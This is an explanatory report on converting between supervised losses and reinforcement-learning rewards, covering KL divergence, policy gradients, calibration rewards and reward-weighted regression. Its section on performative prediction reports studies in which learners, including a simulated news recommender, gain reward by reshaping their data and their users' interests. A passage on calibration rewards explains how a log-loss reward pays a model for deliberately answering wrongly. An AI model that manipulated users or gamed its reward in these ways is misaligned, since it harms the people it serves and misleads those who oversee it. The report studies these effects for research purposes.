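# Reductions between supervised learning losses and reinforcement learning rewards

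## Losses, rewards, and what a conversion between them can preserve

Supervised learning and reinforcement learning train a machine-learning model with different kinds of feedback. In supervised learning, each training example comes with an answer, such as the correct label for a photograph or the next word of a text, and a loss measures how far the model's prediction is from that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a reward, a number that rates its action but doesn't show whether another action would have scored higher. The goal of training is to make the loss small or the reward large.

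Since the 1980s, researchers have repeatedly converted reinforcement learning problems into supervised learning problems, and vice versa. Part of the motive is practical, since supervised training is generally more stable and it would be useful to treat reward maximisation as a case of it. *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) describes reinforcement learning as supervised learning on "good data", which makes finding that data the hard part. Other conversions run the opposite way and treat a prediction as an action that earns a reward. Conversions vary greatly in how much of the original problem they preserve.

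### Losses, policies and returns

The usual loss here is the negative log-likelihood. A model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to each answer $y$ given an input $x$, and its loss on an example is $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, using the natural logarithm. If a spam filter gives the right label probability 0.9, its loss is 0.11. If it gives that label probability 0.1, its loss is 2.30, and the loss grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. Maximum likelihood means choosing $\theta$ to minimize the average loss over a dataset. For a language model, which writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, the loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

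On the reinforcement learning side the standard setting is the Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it by six ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it, each multiplied by one more factor of $\gamma$ than the last. The quantity to maximise is the expected return,

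$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

This average is over the randomness of both the policy and the environment. Several of the later disputes are about conversions that don't distinguish the two.

Discounting makes early rewards count for more. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. If runs have a known, finite length, one can set $\gamma = 1$ and add up the rewards. When a run lasts a single step, the problem is a bandit, or a contextual bandit if the system sees some input before it acts. Choosing which advertisement to show on a web page, with a click as the reward, is a contextual bandit.

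A language model fits these definitions. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the state. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, instead treat the whole response as one action, with a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

Put side by side, the two objectives look more alike than one might expect:

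$$\text{likelihood: } \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{data}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \qquad \text{reward: } \ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

Apart from the logarithm, the thing to notice is what each average runs over. The likelihood averages over a dataset that stays put while $\theta$ changes. The reward averages over the model's own outputs, so every change to $\theta$ also changes the data. As Davis and Recht remark, most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, with the catch that the model under training wrote the outputs. (The formula behind the resemblance is the policy gradient, which weights log-likelihood gradients by return.)

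In on-policy training, the current policy collects fresh experience for each update. In the classic off-policy arrangement, a buffer stores experience from a succession of policies, and the next update uses all of it. Offline training, the subject of the tutorial by Levine and colleagues, uses a fixed dataset collected once by some behaviour policy, possibly an unknown one. The learner does not interact with the environment until deployment. The simplest way to use such a dataset is behaviour cloning, or plain imitation, which ignores the rewards and fits a policy to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, this recovers the behaviour policy, including its mistakes.

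### KL divergence in its two directions

A good deal of what separates the conversions comes down to how one measures the difference between two probability distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. If $p$ is the target and $q$ the model's fit, then forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, averages over samples from the target, while reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, averages over samples from the fit.

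Maximum likelihood minimises forward KL because the average log loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ plus the entropy of the target $p$, which does not depend on the model $q$. The blog post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) derives this and gives a practical reason for using forward KL. It is the only f-divergence whose gradient a trainer can estimate from samples of the target alone, without knowing their probabilities under the target. Reverse KL instead requires samples from the model and a way to score them against the target, such as a reward.

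If the model can represent the target exactly, both directions have the same minimum, at $q = p$, so the choice doesn't affect where training should end. The choice matters when the model can't represent the target exactly. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) gives an example with two binary variables that are both 0 with probability 1/4 and both 1 with probability 3/4, and a model that must treat them as independent. Similarly, suppose a quarter of the place names in a collection are "New York" and the rest are "Los Angeles", and the model must pick the first and second words independently.

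Maximum likelihood then matches how often each word occurs. "Los Angeles" gets 9/16 and "New York" 1/16, so the fit covers both peaks, but "Los York" and "New Angeles" get 3/16 each, and three eighths of the output consists of names the target never produces. Under reverse KL any probability at all on "Los York" makes the divergence infinite. The fit has to put everything on one real name, at a cost of $\log(4/3) = 0.29$ for "Los Angeles" or $\log 4 = 1.39$ for "New York", and the heavier peak wins. (Minka also lets the total mass of the fit vary. Holding it at 1, as here, does not change which peak survives.)

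| Fit | "New York" | "Los Angeles" | Mixed-up names | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over both peaks | 1/16 | 9/16 | 3/8 | 0.56 | infinite |
| Heavier peak only | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0.29 |

Each fit is the best available by one measure and infinitely bad by the other.

The pattern is general. For any target made of separate, non-overlapping peaks, when the fit must be one of those peaks, *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, proves that the reverse KL of choosing a peak is minus the logarithm of its weight. Nothing in that expression depends on the peaks left out. Forward KL behaves quite differently: if the data put probability $a$ on some region and the model puts $b$ there, then

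$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \ \ge\ a \log \frac{a}{b} + (1-a) \log \frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

a bound from *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) that grows without limit as $b$ goes to zero. A model trained by maximum likelihood therefore can't afford to drop anything in its data, and if its capacity is limited it may end up too diffuse, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes.

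Researchers call forward KL "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". These labels describe how a distribution is fitted to a given target. In reward training with a KL penalty, the reward, the starting model and the penalty together determine the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, warn against applying the labels to that setting without examining whether they hold.

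### What a conversion can preserve

In computer science, a reduction solves a hard problem by turning it into easier ones and translating their solutions back. Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Reductions that Really Work*, illustrate how this can go wrong with the standard way of sorting examples into $k$ classes, which is to train one yes-or-no predictor per class. If the predictors err at an average rate $\epsilon$, the combined classifier errs at a rate of at most $(k-1)\epsilon$. But when the problem is noisy, the best possible predictors may not produce the best classifier. Suppose three classes have true probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Each class is more likely absent than present, so the best yes-or-no predictors all answer no. The system then guesses at random and is wrong two thirds of the time, while always choosing the most likely class would be wrong only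 60% of the time. Training the predictors to estimate probabilities with a squared loss, and then picking the class with the largest estimate, fixes this.

Theorists sometimes define "reduction" strictly. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) defines a reduction from reinforcement learning to regression as an algorithm that calls a regression solver a limited number of times and outputs a policy with a guaranteed level of performance. Most of the conversions in this history are looser. They rewrite one objective in terms of the other, and the result may be an exact identity, an inequality, or little more than a procedure that resembles the original. Because this report uses "reduction" in the looser sense, it is especially important to specify what each one preserves. A reduction may preserve any of five things: the best policy, the ranking of policies, the gradient, a bound on the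 loss of return, and the source of the training data.

A conversion preserves the best policy if any perfect solution to the new problem also solves the old one. Beygelzimer and colleagues call such a reduction consistent and treat consistency as a basic requirement. Some well-known conversions don't meet it. For example, Levine (2018) points out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that treating control as inference produces a policy that optimises an objective slightly different from expected reward.

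Preserving the whole ranking of policies is a stronger requirement than preserving the best policy. If three actions have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, swapping the last two rewards keeps the best action the same but reverses the order of the others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the two kinds of agreement between reward functions separately and shows that only three kinds of change, alone or combined, preserve the ranking. The first multiplies all rewards by a positive constant. The second shifts reward among the possible next states while keeping its average for each state and action the same. The third is potential shaping, which adds a bonus at each step equal to the discounted value of some function at the next state minus its value at the current one, so that over a run the bonuses cancel except at the ends. The full ranking matters because a model of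 limited capacity often can't represent the best policy, and even perfect optimisation then leads to whichever policy ranks highest among those it can represent.

Gradient-based training depends on an objective's slope as well as on how it ranks policies. The logarithm of expected return ranks policies exactly as expected return does, but its gradient is the gradient of expected return divided by that return. With one prompt, this only changes the step size. With many prompts, averaging the logarithms instead of the expected returns changes how much improvement on one prompt counts relative to another. Davis and Recht make this point about increasing transformations of the probability of a correct answer. These transformations all give equivalent problems for a single question, and they share a maximum if the model is expressive enough to answer every question correctly. Between these two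 cases, their practical effect is hard to predict. Two objectives can also have the same gradient at one policy but different gradients as soon as training changes that policy.

Training never reaches the exact optimum in practice, so a useful conversion must bound regret, the gap between what a solution achieves and the best achievable. Specifically, it should limit regret on the original problem in terms of regret on the new one. For the repaired $k$-class method, Beygelzimer and colleagues show that if the average squared-loss regret is $\rho$, the classifier's regret is at most $\sqrt{2k\rho}$. With ten classes and $\rho = 0.001$, the bound is about 0.14, and reducing it tenfold requires reducing $\rho$ a hundredfold. For a policy, the corresponding guarantee is that a nearly minimal supervised loss implies a nearly optimal return, which consistency alone does not ensure.

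A conversion can also change where the data come from. Supervised objectives are appealing largely because they can be trained on a fixed dataset, without collecting new experience after every update. But if the behaviour policy never took some action, the dataset contains no evidence about that action's reward, whatever loss is used. An identity that holds for data from the current policy may also fail for older data, even though the formula is unchanged.

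### The two-action example

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows these differences. It has one state, one step and two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.7. The gamble gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.4. The behaviour policy took each action half the time, so a typical hundred runs contain 50 safe actions with reward 0.7, 20 gambles with reward 1, and 30 gambles with reward 0.

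A policy here is a single number $q$, the probability of playing safe, and its expected return is

$$J(q) = 0.7q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.3q.$$

The behaviour policy, with $q = 0.5$, earns 0.55 on average. The best policy always chooses the safe action and earns 0.7, but the largest payoff in the data, 1, appears only after a gamble.

Plain imitation minimises $-\tfrac12 \log q - \tfrac12 \log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.5$, so it also earns 0.55. Its loss is also a poor guide to return. The policies $q = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$ have the same loss, 1.20, but earn 0.67 and 0.43. The best policy has infinite loss because it gives probability zero to half of the recorded actions. At $q = 0.5$ the gradient of the imitation loss is zero, but expected return still increases with $q$ at a rate of 0.3.

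The example isolates the difference between a good choice and a lucky outcome. Because it has only one step, it can't show what happens when a method has to combine good parts of different runs. Each later conversion starts from this same problem and yields a value of $q$, so the results can be compared using $0.4 + 0.3q$.

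## Prediction as a one-step reinforcement problem, from the 1980s on

In the early 1980s Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson built a controller that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart ran off its track, from which it had to learn which pushes to avoid. Much of the work on neural networks at the time assumed a teacher who supplied the correct output for every input. Barto and Sutton called that kind of feedback instructive, and called feedback that only scores the learner's own answer evaluative.

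Suppose a learner has to label a photograph as a cat, a dog, a horse or a sheep, and it answers "dog". If the feedback is "cat", the learner can work out the loss of every prediction it might have made. If the feedback is a score of 0, it can rule out only "dog", which leaves three possible labels. Instructive feedback (the label) can be turned into evaluative feedback (the score) by hiding the label and using it only to compute the score, but there is no such method for the opposite conversion. Paul Christiano, in Arbital's *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, quotes Barto's remark that one can convert any supervised task into a reinforcement learning task in this way. Christiano treats supervised learning as the special case in which the information a learner receives does not depend on its behaviour, so it does not need to explore and can reuse its data.

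### The policy gradient identity

A learner with only evaluative feedback can't directly differentiate its reward with respect to its parameters, because the parameters affect the reward through an action it picks at random, and the reward arrives as a number without a formula. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) solved this problem for networks with randomly acting units. Its algorithms, which Williams named REINFORCE, change the parameters in a direction that on average follows the gradient of expected reward.

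The derivation takes a few lines. For a single input $x$, the expected reward is a sum over possible outputs:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

The reward of a given output does not depend on $\theta$, so differentiating affects only the probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This is not yet an average that one can estimate by sampling, because the gradients $\nabla_\theta p_\theta$ are not probabilities. But the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, which means that $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$. Substituting this gives

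$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The learner can sample an output, observe its reward, and update as supervised learning would if that output were the correct answer, with the step scaled by the reward.

The same argument applies to trajectories of many steps. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on $\theta$, so their gradient is zero, and the learner needs no model of the environment.

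In the two-action example, if $q$ itself is the parameter and starts at 0.5, the slope of $\log q$ is 2 and the slope of $\log(1-q)$ is $-2$. Each safe run contributes $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$, each winning gamble contributes $-2$, and each losing gamble contributes nothing. Over the typical hundred runs the average is $(50 \times 1.4 - 20 \times 2)/100 = 0.3$, which equals the slope of expected return. If the policy supplies fresh runs as it changes, the average stays at 0.3, and training pushes $q$ from 0.5, where plain imitation stopped, to 1, for a return of 0.7.

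One can also subtract a constant, called a baseline, from every reward. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla \log p$ is zero and the expected gradient stays the same, but the noise changes. With a baseline of 0.55, the average return at $q = 0.5$, the three contributions become 0.3, $-0.9$ and 1.1. Their average is still 0.3, but their variance falls from 1.69 to 0.48.

### Two rewards for the same prediction

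Applying this to a prediction problem requires deciding what counts as the action. Suppose an input has label A 70% of the time and label B otherwise, and nothing in the input indicates which label it will have.

In one version the action is a label, and the reward is 1 if it matches the true label and 0 if not. If the true label is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, a model that chooses A with probability $q$ has an expected reward of $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$. This is also its expected accuracy. It is largest at $q = 1$, so the best policy always chooses A.

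In the other version, the action is the whole probability distribution. The model outputs $q$, its probability for A, the environment draws the label, and the reward is the negative of a loss. The loss can be $-\log$ of the probability the model gave to the drawn label, or the Brier score, which is the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome (1 for A, 0 for B). Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected score by stating the true probability. If the true probability of A is 0.7, the expected Brier score is $0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2$, whose derivative, $2q - 1.4$, is zero at $q = 0.7$.

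| Probability on A | Expected match reward | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | infinite | 0.30 |

Between 0.7 and 1, the match reward keeps rising while both losses get worse. The scoring-rule reward is exactly the supervised loss with the sign changed, so it preserves the ranking of all predictors. The match reward preserves only the most likely label. We can recover the match solution from the supervised solution by picking the label with the larger probability, but we can't recover the 0.7 from the answer A alone.

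The match reward also changes the speed of learning. When an example has a single right label $y^*$, every other output earns zero, and Williams's average reduces to

$$p_\theta(y^* \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x),$$

which is the supervised gradient multiplied by the model's current probability of being right. (Dividing by that probability recovers the supervised gradient, a rewriting that matters for the fine-tuning of language models.) A model that gives the right answer probability 0.001 takes an average step a thousand times smaller than under the log loss, although the log loss treats this as a serious error.

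Davis and Recht describe a procedure that maximises the ordinary likelihood using only right-or-wrong feedback. For each training example, it samples from the model until an output equals the label, then raises that output's log-probability. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.001, the procedure needs a thousand samples on average to make an update that a supervised learner makes at once by reading the label.

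### Next-token prediction as a reinforcement task

In 2025 several groups applied reinforcement learning to the standard training task of language models, predicting the next token of ordinary text, to let the model write out some reasoning before it predicts. Evaluative feedback is useful here because the text contains no correct reasoning for the model to imitate.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a match reward. The model reads the start of a text, writes a chain of reasoning and makes a prediction, which earns 1 if it matches the actual continuation and 0 otherwise. They began with a 14-billion-parameter model already trained to reason, drew the text from competition mathematics, and skipped positions that a small model could predict easily. On held-out text, the trained model's accuracy was 45.1% on the easiest of three sets of positions and 23.8%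 on the hardest, compared with 41.6% and 20.4% for the original model predicting directly. A match reward trains accuracy, so these gains don't show whether the model's probabilities also improved.

Early training was hard for the reason just derived. When Dong and colleagues asked the original model to reason first, its accuracy on the easiest positions was 3.3%. At least one of eight attempts was right at only 8.5% to 19% of positions, depending on the wording of the prompt. Their algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, so eight wrong attempts produce no gradient, even though the dataset contains the correct token.

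*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) extends the idea from the next token to the next segment of unlabelled text. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, changed the reward instead. They score a piece of reasoning $c$ by how much it raises the log-probability of the token $x_t$ that actually follows:

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

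where $\bar p$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. Averaged over the true distribution of the next token, this reward equals the log loss without the reasoning minus the log loss with it. It is therefore a scoring-rule reward. Suppose the next token is A 70% of the time and the copy gives it 0.5. Reasoning that moves the prediction to 0.7 earns 0.08 on average, while reasoning that moves it to 0.9 loses 0.07. A match reward would prefer the 0.9.

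The logarithmic reward also gives a signal at every position, including those where the model's most likely token is wrong. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model this way, and its average score on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3 to 36.0. Ordinary next-token training on the same tokens gave 30.9. After identical further training of both models, the gap narrowed, with scores of 42.5 and 39.9. They report that the method also beats the match reward by nearly 4%. They object that Dong and colleagues started from a model with strong reasoning habits, which makes it hard to tell whether the match reward helps a base model. Their own comparison with ordinary training changes two things at once, because the model trained with rewards also learns to reason before it answers.

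### Rewards for calibrated probabilities

A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence, 70% are correct. The match reward gives it no reason to be. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a language model write an answer followed by a confidence $q$, and subtracted a Brier score from the match reward. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

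$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best confidence for any answer is $q = p$, which gives a reward of $p^2$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. In the 70% case, answering A with confidence 0.7 gives a reward of 0.49, and answering B with confidence 0.3 gives 0.09.

Damani and colleagues show that the log loss doesn't work as well as the Brier score. With the log loss, a calibrated answer that is right half the time earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, whereas an answer that is certainly wrong, given with confidence 0, earns 0. The model therefore gets more reward by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving correctness more weight lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it. Fixing this requires a bounded scoring rule, so that the penalty for uncertainty can't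 outweigh the reward for being correct.

The combined reward was tested on a 7-billion-parameter model with questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. Accuracy was 62.1%, about the same as the 63.0% from the match reward alone. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten confidence bands, fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets, calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 with the match reward, and 0.21 with the combined reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination. In this work, the confidence is a number that the model writes about the one answer it chose, and the probabilities with which it samples answers can still collapse onto a single answer.

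Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, correct those probabilities directly. Their model chooses among listed options and assigns a probability to each. It samples an option $a$ and receives

$$r(a) = d(a) - p_\theta(a),$$

where $d(a)$ is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if not. A correct answer earns less if the model was already confident in it, and a wrong answer costs more. Treating $r$ as a constant and applying Williams's identity gives

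$$\sum_a p_\theta(a)\,\big[d(a) - p_\theta(a)\big]\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a) = \sum_a \big[d(a) - p_\theta(a)\big]\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(a) = -\nabla_\theta\, \tfrac12 \sum_a \big[p_\theta(a) - d(a)\big]^2.$$

The right-hand side is the negative gradient of half the Brier score summed over the options. In the 70% case, the slope with respect to the probability of A is $1.4 - 2q$. At $q = 0.5$ this is 0.4, the same as for the match reward. But the match reward's slope stays at 0.4 up to $q = 1$, while the corrected slope falls to zero at $q = 0.7$.

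The words "treating $r$ as a constant" matter here. The derivation of the identity assumed that the reward of an output does not depend on $\theta$, and this reward does. Maximising its expected value in earnest, with the dependence included, would lead to $q = 0.6$, where the expected reward is 0.02. At the calibrated answer of 0.7 it is exactly 0. So the procedure descends a supervised loss by means of a policy gradient, and it would be wrong to describe it as finding the policy with the highest expected reward. (Hatamizadeh and colleagues also hold their reward constant when they update the model.)

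For the same reason, the correction is unsuitable when the goal is to maximize reward. In the two-action example, subtracting the action's probability from the payoff gives a slope of $1.3 - 2q$, so training stops at $q = 0.65$, where the return is 0.595 instead of 0.7.

Gan and colleagues compared this reward with a supervised loss that adds the log loss and the Brier score. Both models trained for 1,000 steps, of which the first 200 were the same supervised warm-up. On 10,027 test decisions, accuracy was 71.7% with the reward and 72.0% with the loss, a difference within the margin of error. Calibration error was 0.076 with the reward and 0.093 with the loss, and it was lower with the reward in each of three repetitions. The reward-trained model did slightly worse when evidence was missing, giving a firm answer to 21.6% of unanswerable questions, against 17.5% for the loss-trained model.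 The calibration gain is modest, and rescaling the outputs with one constant fitted to labelled data largely removes such differences between their models. More interestingly, scoring only sampled answers after the warm-up reduced accuracy by almost nothing. With a short list of options and 32 samples per question, the model tries most of the plausible answers anyway, which a model choosing among tens of thousands of tokens can't do.

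### Predictions that change what they predict

So far we have assumed that the prediction does not affect the true label. In reinforcement learning we do not assume this, because actions normally change what happens next. If a prediction can affect the data, a system trained to maximise reward may earn more by making the world easier to predict.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general problem its name: a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Write $p_\theta(z)$ for the distribution of data $z$ that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. The loss that the model then incurs is its performative risk, $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta}[\ell(z;\theta)]$. The product rule and Williams's identity split the gradient of this risk into two parts:

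$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(z;\theta)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\big].$$

The left term improves the predictions for the data as they are, and the right term changes the data to lower the loss. Supervised training computes only the left term, even when the data respond to the model.

A developer who notices that the data have shifted will usually retrain on the new data, and may do so again. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a performatively stable model, which has the lowest loss of any model on the data it brings about. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss after accounting for its own effect on the data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that an optimal model's performative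 risk is never higher than a stable model's.

Retraining can converge to the forecast with the highest performative risk. Suppose an agency publishes a probability $q$ that a bank will fail, and worried depositors make the true probability $0.2 + 0.6q$. Retraining replaces each forecast with the failure rate that the last one produced, so a first forecast of 0.3 leads to 0.38, then 0.43, and eventually 0.5. At 0.5 the forecast is perfectly calibrated, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. The performative risk of a forecast $q$ is $0.2 + 0.2q - 0.2q^2$, which is highest at 0.5 and lowest, at 0.2, when $q$ is 0 or 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases of this kind, in which methods for finding stable points converge to the worst possible risk.

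The example also shows why lower risk may not be desirable. Announcing 0 and announcing 1 earn the same score, so a forecaster rewarded for accuracy has no reason to prefer either, even though the bank fails 20% of the time after the first announcement and 80% of the time after the second. Checking the forecasts against events would not reveal whether the forecaster had influenced them, since *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds that some predictors actively shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

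Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested when learning algorithms act on this kind of gain. In their supervised test, a model predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. If the prediction for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other number has no variance at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next step easier. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this, as one would expect from the left term alone.

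They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often did sacrifice present accuracy to make later data easier to predict. The loss function was unchanged, but the added selection step compared learners on results that their own earlier predictions had helped cause, so the right-hand term could influence training.

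A second test used a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so only the immediate reward counts and the agent should defect. A plain REINFORCE agent did so, but population-based training again produced cooperation, even when selection followed every step. This is partly because an agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, and so tends to be receiving the benefit of its previous move. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, can make the same mistake without any outer selection. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the experimenters chose a favourable starting memory and state.

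Their largest experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, with and without population-based selection. With selection, they became accurate sooner, and the users' interests and the mix of users changed more. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, selection caused extra change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good before it can benefit from changing its audience. The experiment shows that the training procedure can amplify a recommender's effect on users without any change in the measure of success, but it can't show how large that effect is on a real platform, because the effect is built into the simulation.

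Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit from its actions went to another learner. In both small tests, the learners then behaved much as they did under ordinary training, apart from some cooperation in small populations with very frequent selection. The method failed in the news simulation, where the copies diverged and came to require different predictions.

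Training on a fixed dataset removes the gain. The examples exist before the model makes any prediction, so $p_\theta(z)$ does not depend on $\theta$, and the right-hand term vanishes because $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)$ is zero. Selecting among many models doesn't restore it, because no model's predictions affect the examples it is scored on. (Whether a trained model itself pursues its reward is a separate question.) The data depend on $\theta$ again once a developer collects them from a deployed model's users. If the developer only retrains on those data, each round still follows the left-hand term. If the developer also chooses between versions by how well each predicts the users it has been serving, that choice selects on the right-hand term as well, much like the copying step in the experiments.

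## Rewards as weights on training examples, 1997 to 2021

Williams's policy gradient holds only for samples from the current policy, so a learner that follows it takes a small step, collects new data and takes another. The relative payoff procedure, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1989, does not follow a gradient and can change the parameters a great deal in a single round. *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) identified circumstances in which the procedure is still guaranteed to increase the average return. The proof treats it as a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a 1977 technique for fitting statistical models when some data are missing.

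*Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) generalised the idea and applied it to robots. In reward-weighted regression, the learner runs its current policy, records the actions and their rewards, and fits a new policy to those actions by maximum likelihood. This fit is an ordinary supervised problem in which the reward is used only to weight each example. The learner then collects new data and repeats the process.

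### A lower bound on the logarithm of expected reward

It isn't obvious why fitting a policy to its own weighted output should improve it. The argument starts from a one-step problem with rewards $R(y) \ge 0$ and expected reward $J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y) R(y)$. Let $w$ be any probability distribution over outputs with positive reward. Multiplying and dividing by $w(y)$ gives

$$\log J(\theta) = \log \sum_y w(y)\, \frac{p_\theta(y) R(y)}{w(y)} \ \ge\ \sum_y w(y) \log \frac{p_\theta(y) R(y)}{w(y)} = L(\theta, w).$$

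This is Jensen's inequality. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The two sides differ by the KL divergence from $w$ to the distribution $p_\theta(y)R(y)/J(\theta)$, so they are equal when $w$ equals that distribution. EM alternates between two steps, starting from the current parameters $\theta_n$.

1. Reweight the policy's outputs by their rewards, which closes the gap: $w_n(y) = p_{\theta_n}(y) R(y) / J(\theta_n)$.
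2. Refit the policy to the reweighted outputs: $\theta_{n+1} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_y w_n(y) \log p_\theta(y)$.

The refit raises the bound, since the other terms in $L$ do not depend on $\theta$. The expected reward therefore cannot fall:

$$\log J(\theta_{n+1}) \ \ge\ L(\theta_{n+1}, w_n) \ \ge\ L(\theta_n, w_n) = \log J(\theta_n).$$

With sampled data, the refit maximises $\sum_i R_i \log p_\theta(y_i)$, and the gradient of this sum at the starting point $\theta_n$ estimates Williams's policy gradient. After the first small step, a policy-gradient learner needs new samples because the policy has changed, whereas reward-weighted regression keeps fitting the old ones until the weighted likelihood stops rising. These later steps no longer follow the gradient of expected reward, but the bound justifies them.

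Peters and Schaal wanted this for a problem that plain imitation handles badly. To move a robot's hand in a given way, a controller must choose a command for every joint, and infinitely many combinations produce the same hand movement. A learner that averages recorded commands can end up with one that does something else entirely. Peters and Schaal divided the robot's positions and velocities into regions in which the relation between commands and movement is nearly linear, so that an average of valid commands is also valid. Within each region, the reward favoured commands close to a default resting behaviour. With a normally distributed policy whose mean is linear in its inputs, the refit becomes weighted least squares,

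$$\theta_{n+1} = (\Phi^\top W \Phi)^{-1}\, \Phi^\top W A,$$

where $\Phi$ holds the inputs, $A$ the recorded actions, and the diagonal matrix $W$ the weights.

A simulated arm with three joints learned to trace a figure of eight in about two hours of real-time training. Its commands were almost identical to the optimal ones computed from a model of the arm. An arm with seven joints took about six hours and followed the path nearly as well, although its commands were further from optimal.

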